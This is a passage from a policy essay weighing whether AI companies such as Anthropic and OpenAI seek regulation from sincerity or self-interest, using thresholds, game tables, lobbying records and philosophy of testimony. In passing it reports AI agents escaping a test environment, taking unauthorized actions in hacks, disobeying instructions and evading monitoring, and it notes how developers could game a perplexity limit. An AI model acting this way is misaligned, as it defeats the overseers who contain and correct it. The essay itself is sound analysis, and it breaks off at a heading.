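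A later disclosure from Anthropic complicates this comparison. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A 10²⁵ threshold is therefore less than a factor of ten below some of the best models in the world, and California's threshold appears to exclude them altogether. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷, as Sacks's figures might suggest, would exempt even more of Anthropic's own models.

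The disclosure also supports Sacks's worry about the future. If better methods let Anthropic build frontier models with less computing power, start-ups will be able to do the same, and a fixed computing threshold will cover more companies every year. Legislators could avoid this by adding a revenue test like California's to the lower threshold, but a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would then count as small.

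A law that covers only the largest developers can still benefit one of them by raising the others' costs. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators access to its models and practices, so a rule requiring such access would cost it less than a competitor that had to start from nothing. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. If such rules mainly protected large companies from small ones, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI should have been on the same side. Their disagreement is easier to explain if each company judged the rule by what it would have to change, though a sincere difference about safety could also explain it.

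### Open-weight developers

The proposed rules may do the most harm to companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Meta and several Chinese laboratories have done this. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards later and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An open-weight developer loses these options once other people have copies, so a regulator has good reason to ask for more proof of safety before release. A rule that made every developer guard its weights against theft could even amount to a ban on publishing them.

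Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models, and free models compete with them for customers. A law that made open release impractical could therefore benefit them much more than one that cost small start-ups $10 million. Which developers a law covered would depend on its criteria. An independent open-weight laboratory might earn too little to meet a revenue threshold, but a threshold based only on computing power would cover it. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so an AI laboratory inside Meta would exceed the state's revenue threshold even if the laboratory itself earned little.

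Rules may burden open models more heavily because those models are more dangerous, so a heavier burden does not prove capture. VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks by noting that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise with few guardrails. Open-weight developers also have commercial interests. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use open releases to seek exemptions from regulation and to gain influence over what other developers build.

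### Slowing down together

Pacing might also benefit the companies by ending a race that none of them can leave alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. The company says that in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

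A simple game shows what a law would change. Two companies each choose to race or slow down, and the table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 6, 6 | 8, 2 |
| A slows down | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn 6 each. A law that makes both slow down leaves each with 5. If company A would otherwise have raced, the law lowers its profit by 1. If company A had already decided to slow down for safety's sake, the law raises its profit from 2 to 5. So a company may have a commercial interest in the law only because it cares about safety. Such a gain is weak evidence that the company does not care about safety, since a company that did not care would have raced, and the law would have lowered its profit.

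Racing is expensive, so the numbers could be different. If slowing down together saved enough on computing power to give each company 7, both would profit from the law even if neither cared about safety. They would then resemble a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to hold something back from their customers. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting it. AI companies would be delaying capabilities to improve safety, which is nearly the reverse, but their customers would still wait longer for better products. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. A government could reduce the danger of a cartel by setting the limits itself and publishing its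 reasons, but it would not remove the danger, because the companies would still lobby over the limits.

Which company gains also depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company is six months ahead of the rest. A ceiling on capability would stop the leader first and let its competitors catch up. A limit on the speed of progress would preserve its lead. A waiting period that only the leader's models were capable enough to trigger would shrink that lead with every generation. Amodei's hope that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage is therefore reasonable for a speed limit that everybody observes, but doubtful for a ceiling. His November plan has elements of both, because it combines a waiting period with a power to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards.

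### Reputation and hype

A company can also gain by asking for a law that never passes. Anthropic's reputation attracts recruits, for example, and Amodei writes that it sometimes has a similar effect on customers and the media. Warnings can also work as advertising, because a model sounds powerful when its maker calls it dangerous, and investors like powerful products.

A law might reduce these reputational gains, since no company stands out for doing what every company has to do. A company that cared only about its reputation would do best to call loudly for a strict law that it expected to fail. Concern for reputation can therefore explain essays and interviews more easily than it can explain hard work to pass a demanding law.

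One reason Amodei gives for wanting commercial success makes commercial and safety motives harder to separate. He says that a company with responsible practices can do more to get its competitors to follow them if it is in the lead, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this view, winning customers is part of the safety plan. The argument could be right, but it is also convenient, because it lets a company describe almost any commercial gain as a gain for safety.

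### Lighter rules in place of stricter ones

Yew and Judge discuss a less obvious benefit, that a company's safety work can steer lawmakers away from binding rules. In 2003, the legal scholar Tim Wu distinguished two ways a business can reduce the burden of the law. It can avoid the law, for example by designing a product that falls outside it, or change the law, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge build on this distinction, adding that technical work can also change the law.

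Yew and Judge's main example for AI safety is model testing. In 2024 Amodei told California that the science of evaluation was young, and that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had urged the federal government in 2023 to help such methods mature. Yew and Judge argue that this focus on testing makes the industry the technical authority on its own risks, and directs attention towards voluntary promises of the form "if our model can do this, we will do that". They argue that a useful test can also help a company keep control over the rules, but they don't claim that the tests fail to protect anyone.

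How much the companies would benefit depends on what would have happened otherwise. A federal law that required only disclosure and overrode state laws would benefit them greatly if it replaced something like the Massachusetts proposal, but would cost them a little if the alternative was no law at all. The White House accord fits Yew and Judge's account well because it has no legal force. The leaked draft fits it in part, because it would have overridden some state laws and made it hard to block a model. Amodei's November plan fits it badly, because it would make testing compulsory, let states go further in most areas and leave companies open to lawsuits. Yew and Judge could still ask who would design the tests, since private evaluators would probably rely on methods and staff from the industry.

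### The choice of yardstick

Companies can also compete over how to measure what a rule limits. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. Lower figures are better, and a model that gave every correct token, or small piece of text, a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people were better able to understand and monitor AI.

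Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three reasons against relying on loss.

His first reason is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Faisal reports the figures that Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

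| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the other two. A developer could evade the limit with almost no sacrifice by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Limiting only pretraining would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wants to track loss alongside overall capability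 after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

It isn't clear that each company chose the measure that favors it. OpenAI had already shown that it could make progress under a limit like Pachocki's. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. But according to the same post, pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would now restrict OpenAI where it is moving fast. Pachocki also admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Kaplan's broader measures would count the results of Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. Each company measures loss on its own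 data and in its own units, so outsiders can't tell which of them a common limit would stop first.

People with no commercial stake in the race had similar doubts about perplexity. The blog post objected, four days before Kaplan did, that the measure covers only pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. Pachocki himself had listed both problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how a company could cheat with a model that never produced the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place, and could advance suddenly when it was lifted.

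Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because the companies could improve the standard later. They expect outsiders to notice the worst cheating, and think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for comparing companies. Kaplan's objections are sound but not enough to justify doing nothing, since a company that wanted to avoid every limit could keep finding real faults in each one. Kaplan did propose other measures, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) rightly argues that measuring AI's part in building new models, and people's ability to monitor them, deserves as much attention as measuring capability.

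### What the advocates would pay

Sacks's fixed costs are probably the smallest part of what the November plan would cost a frontier developer, and the larger costs grow with the company. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. A company that earns $17 billion a quarter takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10%, a six-week delay costs about $780 million in revenue, or 78 times the compliance cost in the earlier example. To make up for it, the company would have to take the entire annual revenue of about sixteen start-ups that earn $50 million a year each. The loss of profit would be smaller, because the company can use its computing power for something else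 in the meantime, but it could be larger if customers moved to a competitor and stayed.

Anthropic adopted that delay voluntarily. The law Amodei wants would require a wait at least four times as long before a new model could help build the next one. This would burden frontier developers most, because their models do most of their research.

The power to block a release adds a risk that is hard to price. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of being blocked for three months, during which it would have earned $1.7 billion. The expected loss is $85 million per model, even if the government never ends up blocking one. The company also has to trust every future administration to use the power fairly.

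Besides paying the evaluators' fees, a company that is audited has to show outsiders things it would rather keep secret. When the research organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A legal right to make such cuts would make audits less commercially damaging, but the public would learn less from them.

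Compared with having no law, the November plan would probably reduce Anthropic's revenue in the short run. The company could still gain relative to competitors that had more to change, and it would be better off than if it slowed down alone. A law that only required companies to publish their procedures would cost Anthropic almost nothing, improve its standing and perhaps keep stricter rules away. The suspicion of self-interest is therefore most plausible when companies ask for the least demanding rules.

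## How can outsiders tell which motive is at work?

Outsiders cannot see into an executive's mind, and Kant doubted that people can see their own motives much better. He admits in the *Groundwork* that sometimes, even after the most searching self-examination, we find no motive except duty that could explain a good act. But he thinks we can never be certain that self-love was not the real cause, because we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have. Whenever he looks closely at what people are trying to do, he finds the "dear self". He concludes that no example can prove that somebody acted from duty, which leaves open the possibility that some people do.

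If Kant is right, an executive who says "we would support this rule even if it cost us money" may be sincere but mistaken.

### Believing what pays

One source of such mistakes is self-serving bias, the tendency to read evidence to suit one's own interests without noticing. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer measured it in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the papers from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small cash bonus for a close guess, and the two then tried to agree on a settlement.

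Some students learned which side they were on before they read the papers. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed awards about $18,600 higher on average than their opponents did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Other students read the same papers and made their guesses before learning their roles. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $6,900, and 6% of the pairs failed to settle.

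The bonus gave everyone a reason to guess accurately, so the students probably believed their own guesses. In follow-up experiments, warning students about the bias did not help, because they expected it to affect their opponents. But asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

AI executives read the evidence knowing which conclusions would help their company. An executive whose company is ahead may sincerely conclude that safety depends on responsible companies staying ahead, and one whose company gives its models away may sincerely conclude that open release is safest. Sincerity isn't enough for moral worth on Isserow's account, which also requires a justified belief that the act is right, and a belief that mainly follows the company's interests isn't well justified.

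### Looking where conscience and profit diverge

Since self-reports are unreliable, the best evidence of motive is what people do when conscience and profit conflict. Kant used the same method when he imagined a philanthropist whose grief had removed every reason to help except duty.

In the earlier example, executives back a rule if their motives add up to at least 5 units. If the rule is profitable, outsiders learn almost nothing about an executive's sense of duty from their support. If the rule threatens profits, so that the commercial motive counts as −3, and the executive still backs it, their duty motive must be at least 8. If they refuse, it is below 8, but outsiders can't tell whether it is 7 or 0.

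Conduct is therefore evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would be more likely to behave that way than a purely self-interested one. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested, and that nine in ten sincere companies and eight in ten self-interested ones would support a disclosure law that costs little to comply with. Learning that the company supports the law should raise the observer's confidence in its sincerity only from 50% to 53%. Suppose instead that half of sincere companies would delay a valuable model for safety's sake, but only one in ten self-interested companies would. A delay should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 83%, while the lack of one should lower it only to 36%, because many sincere companies would not have delayed either.

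Economists call the delay a costly signal, meaning conduct that supports a claim because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. But some costly conduct also improves a company's reputation, and the table shows how this can make the signal unreliable. The delay costs either company 10 in profit, and only the sincere company values the extra safety for its own sake.

| | Sincere company | Purely self-interested company |
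|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | −10 | −10 |
| Value placed on the extra safety | +12 | 0 |
| Total if nobody hears of the delay | +2 | −10 |
| Total if the delay earns 3 in reputation | +5 | −7 |
| Total if the delay earns 11 in reputation | +13 | +1 |

In the last row both companies gain by delaying, so a delay no longer shows which kind of company is behind it. A sacrifice made in private would be better evidence, but outsiders usually learn about such sacrifices from the company itself. Leaked documents and campaign finance records are valuable because they show conduct that nobody meant as advertising.

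### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. He linked to his October reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, who had listed reasons to doubt the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets the two men's lists side by side.

The latest sacrifice is the delay to pretraining, which Amodei says will last at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his statement that no security incident prompted it. A purely self-interested company would have started training as soon as it could. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the American frontier developers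 are rarely more than a few months apart.

There are several reasons to discount the delay as evidence of a moral motive. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was moving its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to secure its weights, because a thief who copied them would have the company's main product. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's stock-market debut. The share sale had already raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so the announcement could not reduce that sum.

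Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, misleading them about its training schedule could also lead to lawsuits. The delay is fairly good evidence of sincerity if Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November. The evaluators inside the company may be able to confirm that it would have.

Pauses that follow an accident are weaker evidence of a moral motive. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after three incidents, Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. A purely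 self-interested company would also have paused, because another incident could have brought lawsuits or a government order.

Amodei's list also includes Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Claude Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability. Self-interest could explain the delay too, since a company would not want its customers to commit crimes with its product. Anthropic's warning about the model was also good publicity. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a sceptical blog post, mentions without endorsing it a theory that Anthropic framed the warning to raise its valuation before the share sale.

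The biological safeguards on Anthropic's models are better evidence. Mowshowitz calls the filtering "crazy aggressive". A purely self-interested company would block the most dangerous requests, because a biological attack planned with its product could ruin it. But it would have little reason to turn away paying biologists whose questions were probably harmless. The strictest filters lose customers and do little for a company's reputation, since few people admire a company for refusing to answer their questions. Anthropic has not said how much business it has lost because of the filters.

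Other items on the list vary in the same way:

- Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China. A purely self-interested company would want the revenue, although it might worry that Chinese customers would copy its models or that sales would anger Washington.
- Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China. A purely self-interested company would probably do the same, because the limits hold back its Chinese competitors.
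- Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War over military uses of its models. A purely self-interested company would normally avoid a fight with a government that can both buy its products and punish it.
- Shortly before the share sale, Anthropic made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. A purely self-interested company might give something to win goodwill at such a moment, but probably not that much.

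Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's choices were expensive and does not think they were part of a hidden scheme. But he thinks other considerations sometimes forced the company's decisions, in ways the public could not always see.

Admitting embedded evaluators may be a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than it seems. Karpf points out that bank examiners can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. He expects that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that matching those salaries with money from Anthropic's backers would compromise them in another way. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's fraudulent accounts. A purely self-interested company would gladly admit evaluators if it expected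 mostly favourable reports and could end the arrangement, but it would be much less willing to grant them access it could not revoke and the right to publish everything they found.

### Support for rules that bind the supporter

A company's support for regulation is better evidence of its motives when the support is unpopular and the rule is expensive to follow. Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025 met only the first condition. The law required little that Anthropic was not already doing, but Amodei says that supporting it was politically dangerous for the company and that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A purely self-interested company would probably have stayed quiet or joined OpenAI in opposing the bill.

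The November plan, by contrast, would cost Anthropic far more, but Amodei published it when, as Lotz reports, calls for new restrictions were growing and the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. A company that cared only about its own interests might have wanted to be on good terms with the incoming Congress.

Self-interest still does not easily explain why the plan lets states go further and leaves companies open to lawsuits, two terms that Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A purely self-interested company would have offered to accept federal rules in return for protection from state laws and lawsuits. However, a proposal in an essay places no burden on Anthropic until legislators act on it, and the company asked for something quite different in private.

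### What Anthropic asked for in private

Anthropic gave its draft bill to only a few congressional offices, so it was not trying to impress the public. Hashim describes several terms that would have protected the company. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have deferred to the department or the evaluators. The evaluators could have certified themselves. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

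A purely self-interested company that expected Congress to pass some law would have written much the same bill. Mowshowitz quotes another explanation from Anthropic's federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, who said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse, since the executive branch had already targeted the company, according to Hashim. That worry explains why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide, but it doesn't explain why the draft required the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model and not the harm of failing to block it.

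The draft also resembled Anthropic's earlier lobbying. In 2024 the company asked California to change SB 1047 so that the state could sue a developer only after a catastrophe happened or was imminent. The legislature made most of the changes Anthropic wanted, but the company never formally endorsed the bill. A purely self-interested company would have lobbied this way or opposed the bill outright, but a sincere company could also have done so if it believed Anthropic's argument that the science was too young for detailed rules. That argument was weaker in October 2026, four months after Amodei had written that the risks were beyond doubt, yet the draft still required imminent danger.

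The difference between the draft and the November plan is the best evidence that commercial interest influenced what Anthropic asked for. It is not conclusive, because lobbyists often ask for what they think can pass, and Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism. But asking for strict rules in public and milder ones in private is what a company would do if it cared mainly about its reputation.

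### Dropped promises and the stock-market listing

Anthropic's original scaling policy implied that the company would pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that version 3.0 of the policy removed the explicit references to pausing. Anthropic had also relaxed an earlier version in May 2025, a week before it released Claude Opus 4. The security standard for that model no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handled its weights.

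A purely self-interested company would drop a promise just before keeping it became expensive. A sincere company might also drop the promise to pause if it thought that stopping alone would only let less careful competitors take the lead. Amodei told Calvin that the company needed the flexibility. That is a reasonable defence of changing the pausing rule, but a sincere company could instead have promised to pause whenever its main competitors did. The timing of the 2025 change is harder to defend.

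These changes also make the six-week delay less informative. A company that chooses to pause can pick a convenient time and length. A promise made in advance can become binding at a very inconvenient time, so keeping it is better evidence of the company's priorities.

Karpf's main evidence is the stock-market listing. He thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because "he is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf wrote this in September, and Anthropic went ahead with the listing in November. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* similarly notes that the company called for a slowdown three days after moving to go public.

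A purely self-interested company would certainly have sold the shares. But few sincere companies that shared Amodei's strategy of leading by example would have turned down $81 billion, because staying in the lead takes enormous amounts of money. The listing should therefore lower an observer's confidence in Anthropic's sincerity only slightly. The same is true of the $500 billion in computing deals on Calvin's list, which Amodei described as ordinary business.

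Karpf's argument is more convincing as a claim about which motive comes first. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. In Simmons's terms, the company supports safety on condition that it does not have to give up too much. The dropped promise to pause and the leaked draft fit this description, but the biological safeguards show that Anthropic will give up at least something for safety.

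### The other companies

The same standard applies to the other large developers, whether or not they have asked for strict rules. A company's support for pacing may consist only of signing a letter. The AI Daily Brief reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a letter in which AI workers asked the US government to help pace development. It also describes an open letter defending open-source AI, which Nvidia and Microsoft led and Anthropic did not sign. The table compares some of the companies' positions with those they would take out of self-interest alone.

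| Company | What it did | What a purely self-interested company would have done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked Congress for licensing in 2023, then opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 | The same, if it expected Congress to do nothing and the state bills to pass |
| OpenAI | Paused its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped | Paused too, but perhaps for less time |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Endorsed the workers' letter on pacing | The same, because signing costs little and pleases staff |
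| Google | Opposed SB 1047 and asked for a light federal law to override state rules | The same |
| Microsoft | Led the letter defending open-source AI | The same, because it rents computers to people who run open models |
| Anthropic | Did not sign that letter | The same, because open models compete with the access it sells |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's code of practice for advanced AI | Opposed the bill, but might have signed the code to make compliance easier |

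Self-interest explains almost everything in the table, but so do sincere beliefs. Google may think fifty sets of state rules wouldn't make anyone safer. Meta may think the risks are exaggerated. It has asked for few safety rules, so its opposition doesn't contradict its public position.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft also lobbied, mostly out of public view, against the part of the EU's AI Act that covers the most capable models. This counts more heavily against OpenAI than against Meta, because Altman was publicly asking for regulation. A purely self-interested company would have preferred to oppose a popular law quietly.

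Arguments about China are weak evidence of which motive is at work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises OpenAI and Google for using the race with China to argue against regulation. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". A purely self-interested company would use the race argument because it works, but someone who feared both China and careless development could use it honestly. Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, although he thinks America's lead leaves room for caution.

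Political spending is more revealing. The largest AI election network, Leading the Future, is a group of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of its main backers.

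Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed Leading the Future's campaign filings. According to the summary of the results in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network and a rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost his primary in June. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

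A purely self-interested executive would pay to defeat lawmakers like Bores. Someone who sincerely wanted a single national law might also oppose state laws, but we would expect them to push hard for a national law with real powers. The November statement that Brockman signed with Altman did not push hard for such a law. His donations are therefore strong evidence that he does not want binding rules as much as the statement suggests. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI, because the money came from him, not the company.

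Anthropic has spent money on the other side, including $20 million for Public First's campaign for AI safeguards. This fits its stated concern for safety, but a purely self-interested company might also have paid to resist a network linked to its main competitor. The election results will make such spending harder to interpret. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost. If opposing regulation now loses elections, supporting it takes less courage than it did in 2025.

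### Better evidence

Anthropic's record makes pure self-interest unlikely, at least in the short term, because the company has made some sacrifices that brought it little benefit. The record also makes it unlikely that Anthropic is indifferent to profit, as Alma was. Outsiders cannot tell from the record whether the company is more like Bruno, whose concern for safety would be enough alone, or Celia, who also needs the prospect of profit. Self-interest is enough to explain most of what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have done about regulation, but that does not prove that their leaders have no other motive.

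Some choices that the companies may soon face would tell outsiders more:

- Anthropic has promised to revise its draft bill. A purely self-interested company would keep the protections for developers wherever it could. A company that meant what Amodei wrote in November would put his terms into the bill, and would oppose a weaker federal law even if that law offered relief from state rules.
- A competitor may release a better model while Anthropic or OpenAI has one of its own waiting for safety work. A purely self-interested company would rush its model out. Waiting would be much better evidence than a delay by the company in the lead.
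- Legislators may propose a ceiling on capability, which would let slower companies catch up with the leader. A purely self-interested leader would argue for a speed limit instead, or find technical faults in every ceiling.
- Congress may consider a bill that lets the government block dangerous models. If OpenAI or Google supported it while it had a real chance of passing, that would count for far more than another statement of principle. A purely self-interested company would praise the bill's aims and ask for more time.

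Companies could also make their future conduct easier to interpret by making commitments now. A frontier developer could publish the test results that would make it stop training, give outside evaluators a permanent right to report whether it had stopped, and agree to pay a large penalty if it had not. A purely self-interested company would avoid such a commitment unless it expected never to reach the limit, so the limit would have to be one that its next few models might cross.

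## Does commercial interest make the companies' warnings weaker evidence?

A legislator who can't tell whether an executive is more like Bruno or Celia still has to decide how much to believe. When AI companies warn that their models could escape control or help someone build a biological weapon, they may gain from the rules that follow. This makes the warning interested testimony, a statement by someone who stands to gain if others believe it. How much this interest weakens the warning as evidence depends on whether the listener has to take the company's word.

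### Arguments and testimony

Anybody can check the reasons offered in an argument, but accepting testimony requires trusting the speaker. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which discusses how AI systems should treat their sources, holds that the speaker's identity adds nothing when the listener can inspect the evidence directly. But many claims depend on expertise, access or judgement that the listener cannot check. In those cases, the speaker's incentives to deceive are relevant information.

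The companies' case for regulation contains both arguments and testimony. Anyone can examine the argument that a company that slows down alone will lose ground to its competitors, and it would be just as strong if a rival's lobbyist had made it. The same is true of Sacks's argument that fixed costs burden small firms most. But outsiders cannot run a company's unreleased models, so the company's statements about what those models can do are testimony.

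Outsiders can sometimes check part of a company's testimony. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to lead to an emergency review group. A legislator can now ask cryptographers how serious the attack is, though she still has to rely on Anthropic to know how much help the models had.

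Warnings about loss of control are often harder to check. A company can publish the full record of a test in which a model disobeyed its instructions, but readers also need to know how many other tests the company ran and what happened in them.

### When is it fair to mention the speaker's interest?

*Arguments X*, a textbook chapter, defines the genetic fallacy as arguing that a claim is true or false solely because of its origin. In one of its examples, a person disbelieves a Wall Street Journal report that lower taxes boost growth because they think the paper always sides with the Republicans. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, explains that the fallacy is traditionally understood as confusing how people came to hold a belief with what justifies it. If a company began testing its models for biological risks only to look more responsible than a competitor, that motive would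 explain why it ran the tests, but it would not show whether the models can help somebody make a virus.

A related mistake is the circumstantial ad hominem, an attack on a person's situation instead of their argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories' pollution is within the law. People may reject the studies as self-serving even though they may be sound. A critic who answered a warning about biological weapons only by saying "regulatory capture" would make the same mistake.

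However, it is often reasonable to consider who is speaking. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2010) lists questions for judging such attacks: whether evidence supports the accusation, whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker's word should count for less. A lawyer may question a witness's honesty because the jury relies on the witness's word. By Walton's standard, a company's commercial interest is a fair reason to give less weight to its account of an unreleased model, but not to reject evidence that others have confirmed.

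Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, denies that the ad hominem fallacy exists, because people seldom actually treat bias as proof of error. He heard a climate scientist tell an audience that people with much to lose from new policies backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested to the scientist that the remark was a warning to examine the critics' arguments very carefully, and the scientist agreed. Hitchcock and Walton disagree mostly about the label "fallacy", since both accept that bias justifies suspicion but does not settle whether a claim is true.

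Suspicion can go too far if it leaves the speaker with no acceptable answer. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993), Krabbe and Walton imagine Wilma, a coal company director, discussing acid rain. If she says the problem is exaggerated, her critics can accuse her of protecting her company. If she says it is serious, they can ask why she works for a company that causes it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out.

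AI executives are in a worse position than Wilma. If they call AI safe, they seem to be protecting sales. If they call it dangerous, critics can ask why they are building it and accuse them of wanting rules that hurt their rivals. Krabbe and Walton would let the charge of bias shift the burden of proof to the speaker, as long as the speaker has a way to meet it. Wilma could cite an independent agency's investigation, and an AI company could cite tests by evaluators it does not control.

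A conflict of interest matters more when the interested person makes the decision. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* points out that a judge with a personal stake must withdraw from a case, but that when we assess somebody's argument, we make the decision. So a company's interest is a strong reason not to let it choose the tests its own models must pass, but a much weaker reason to ignore what it knows about testing.

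### How much should a warning change someone's mind?

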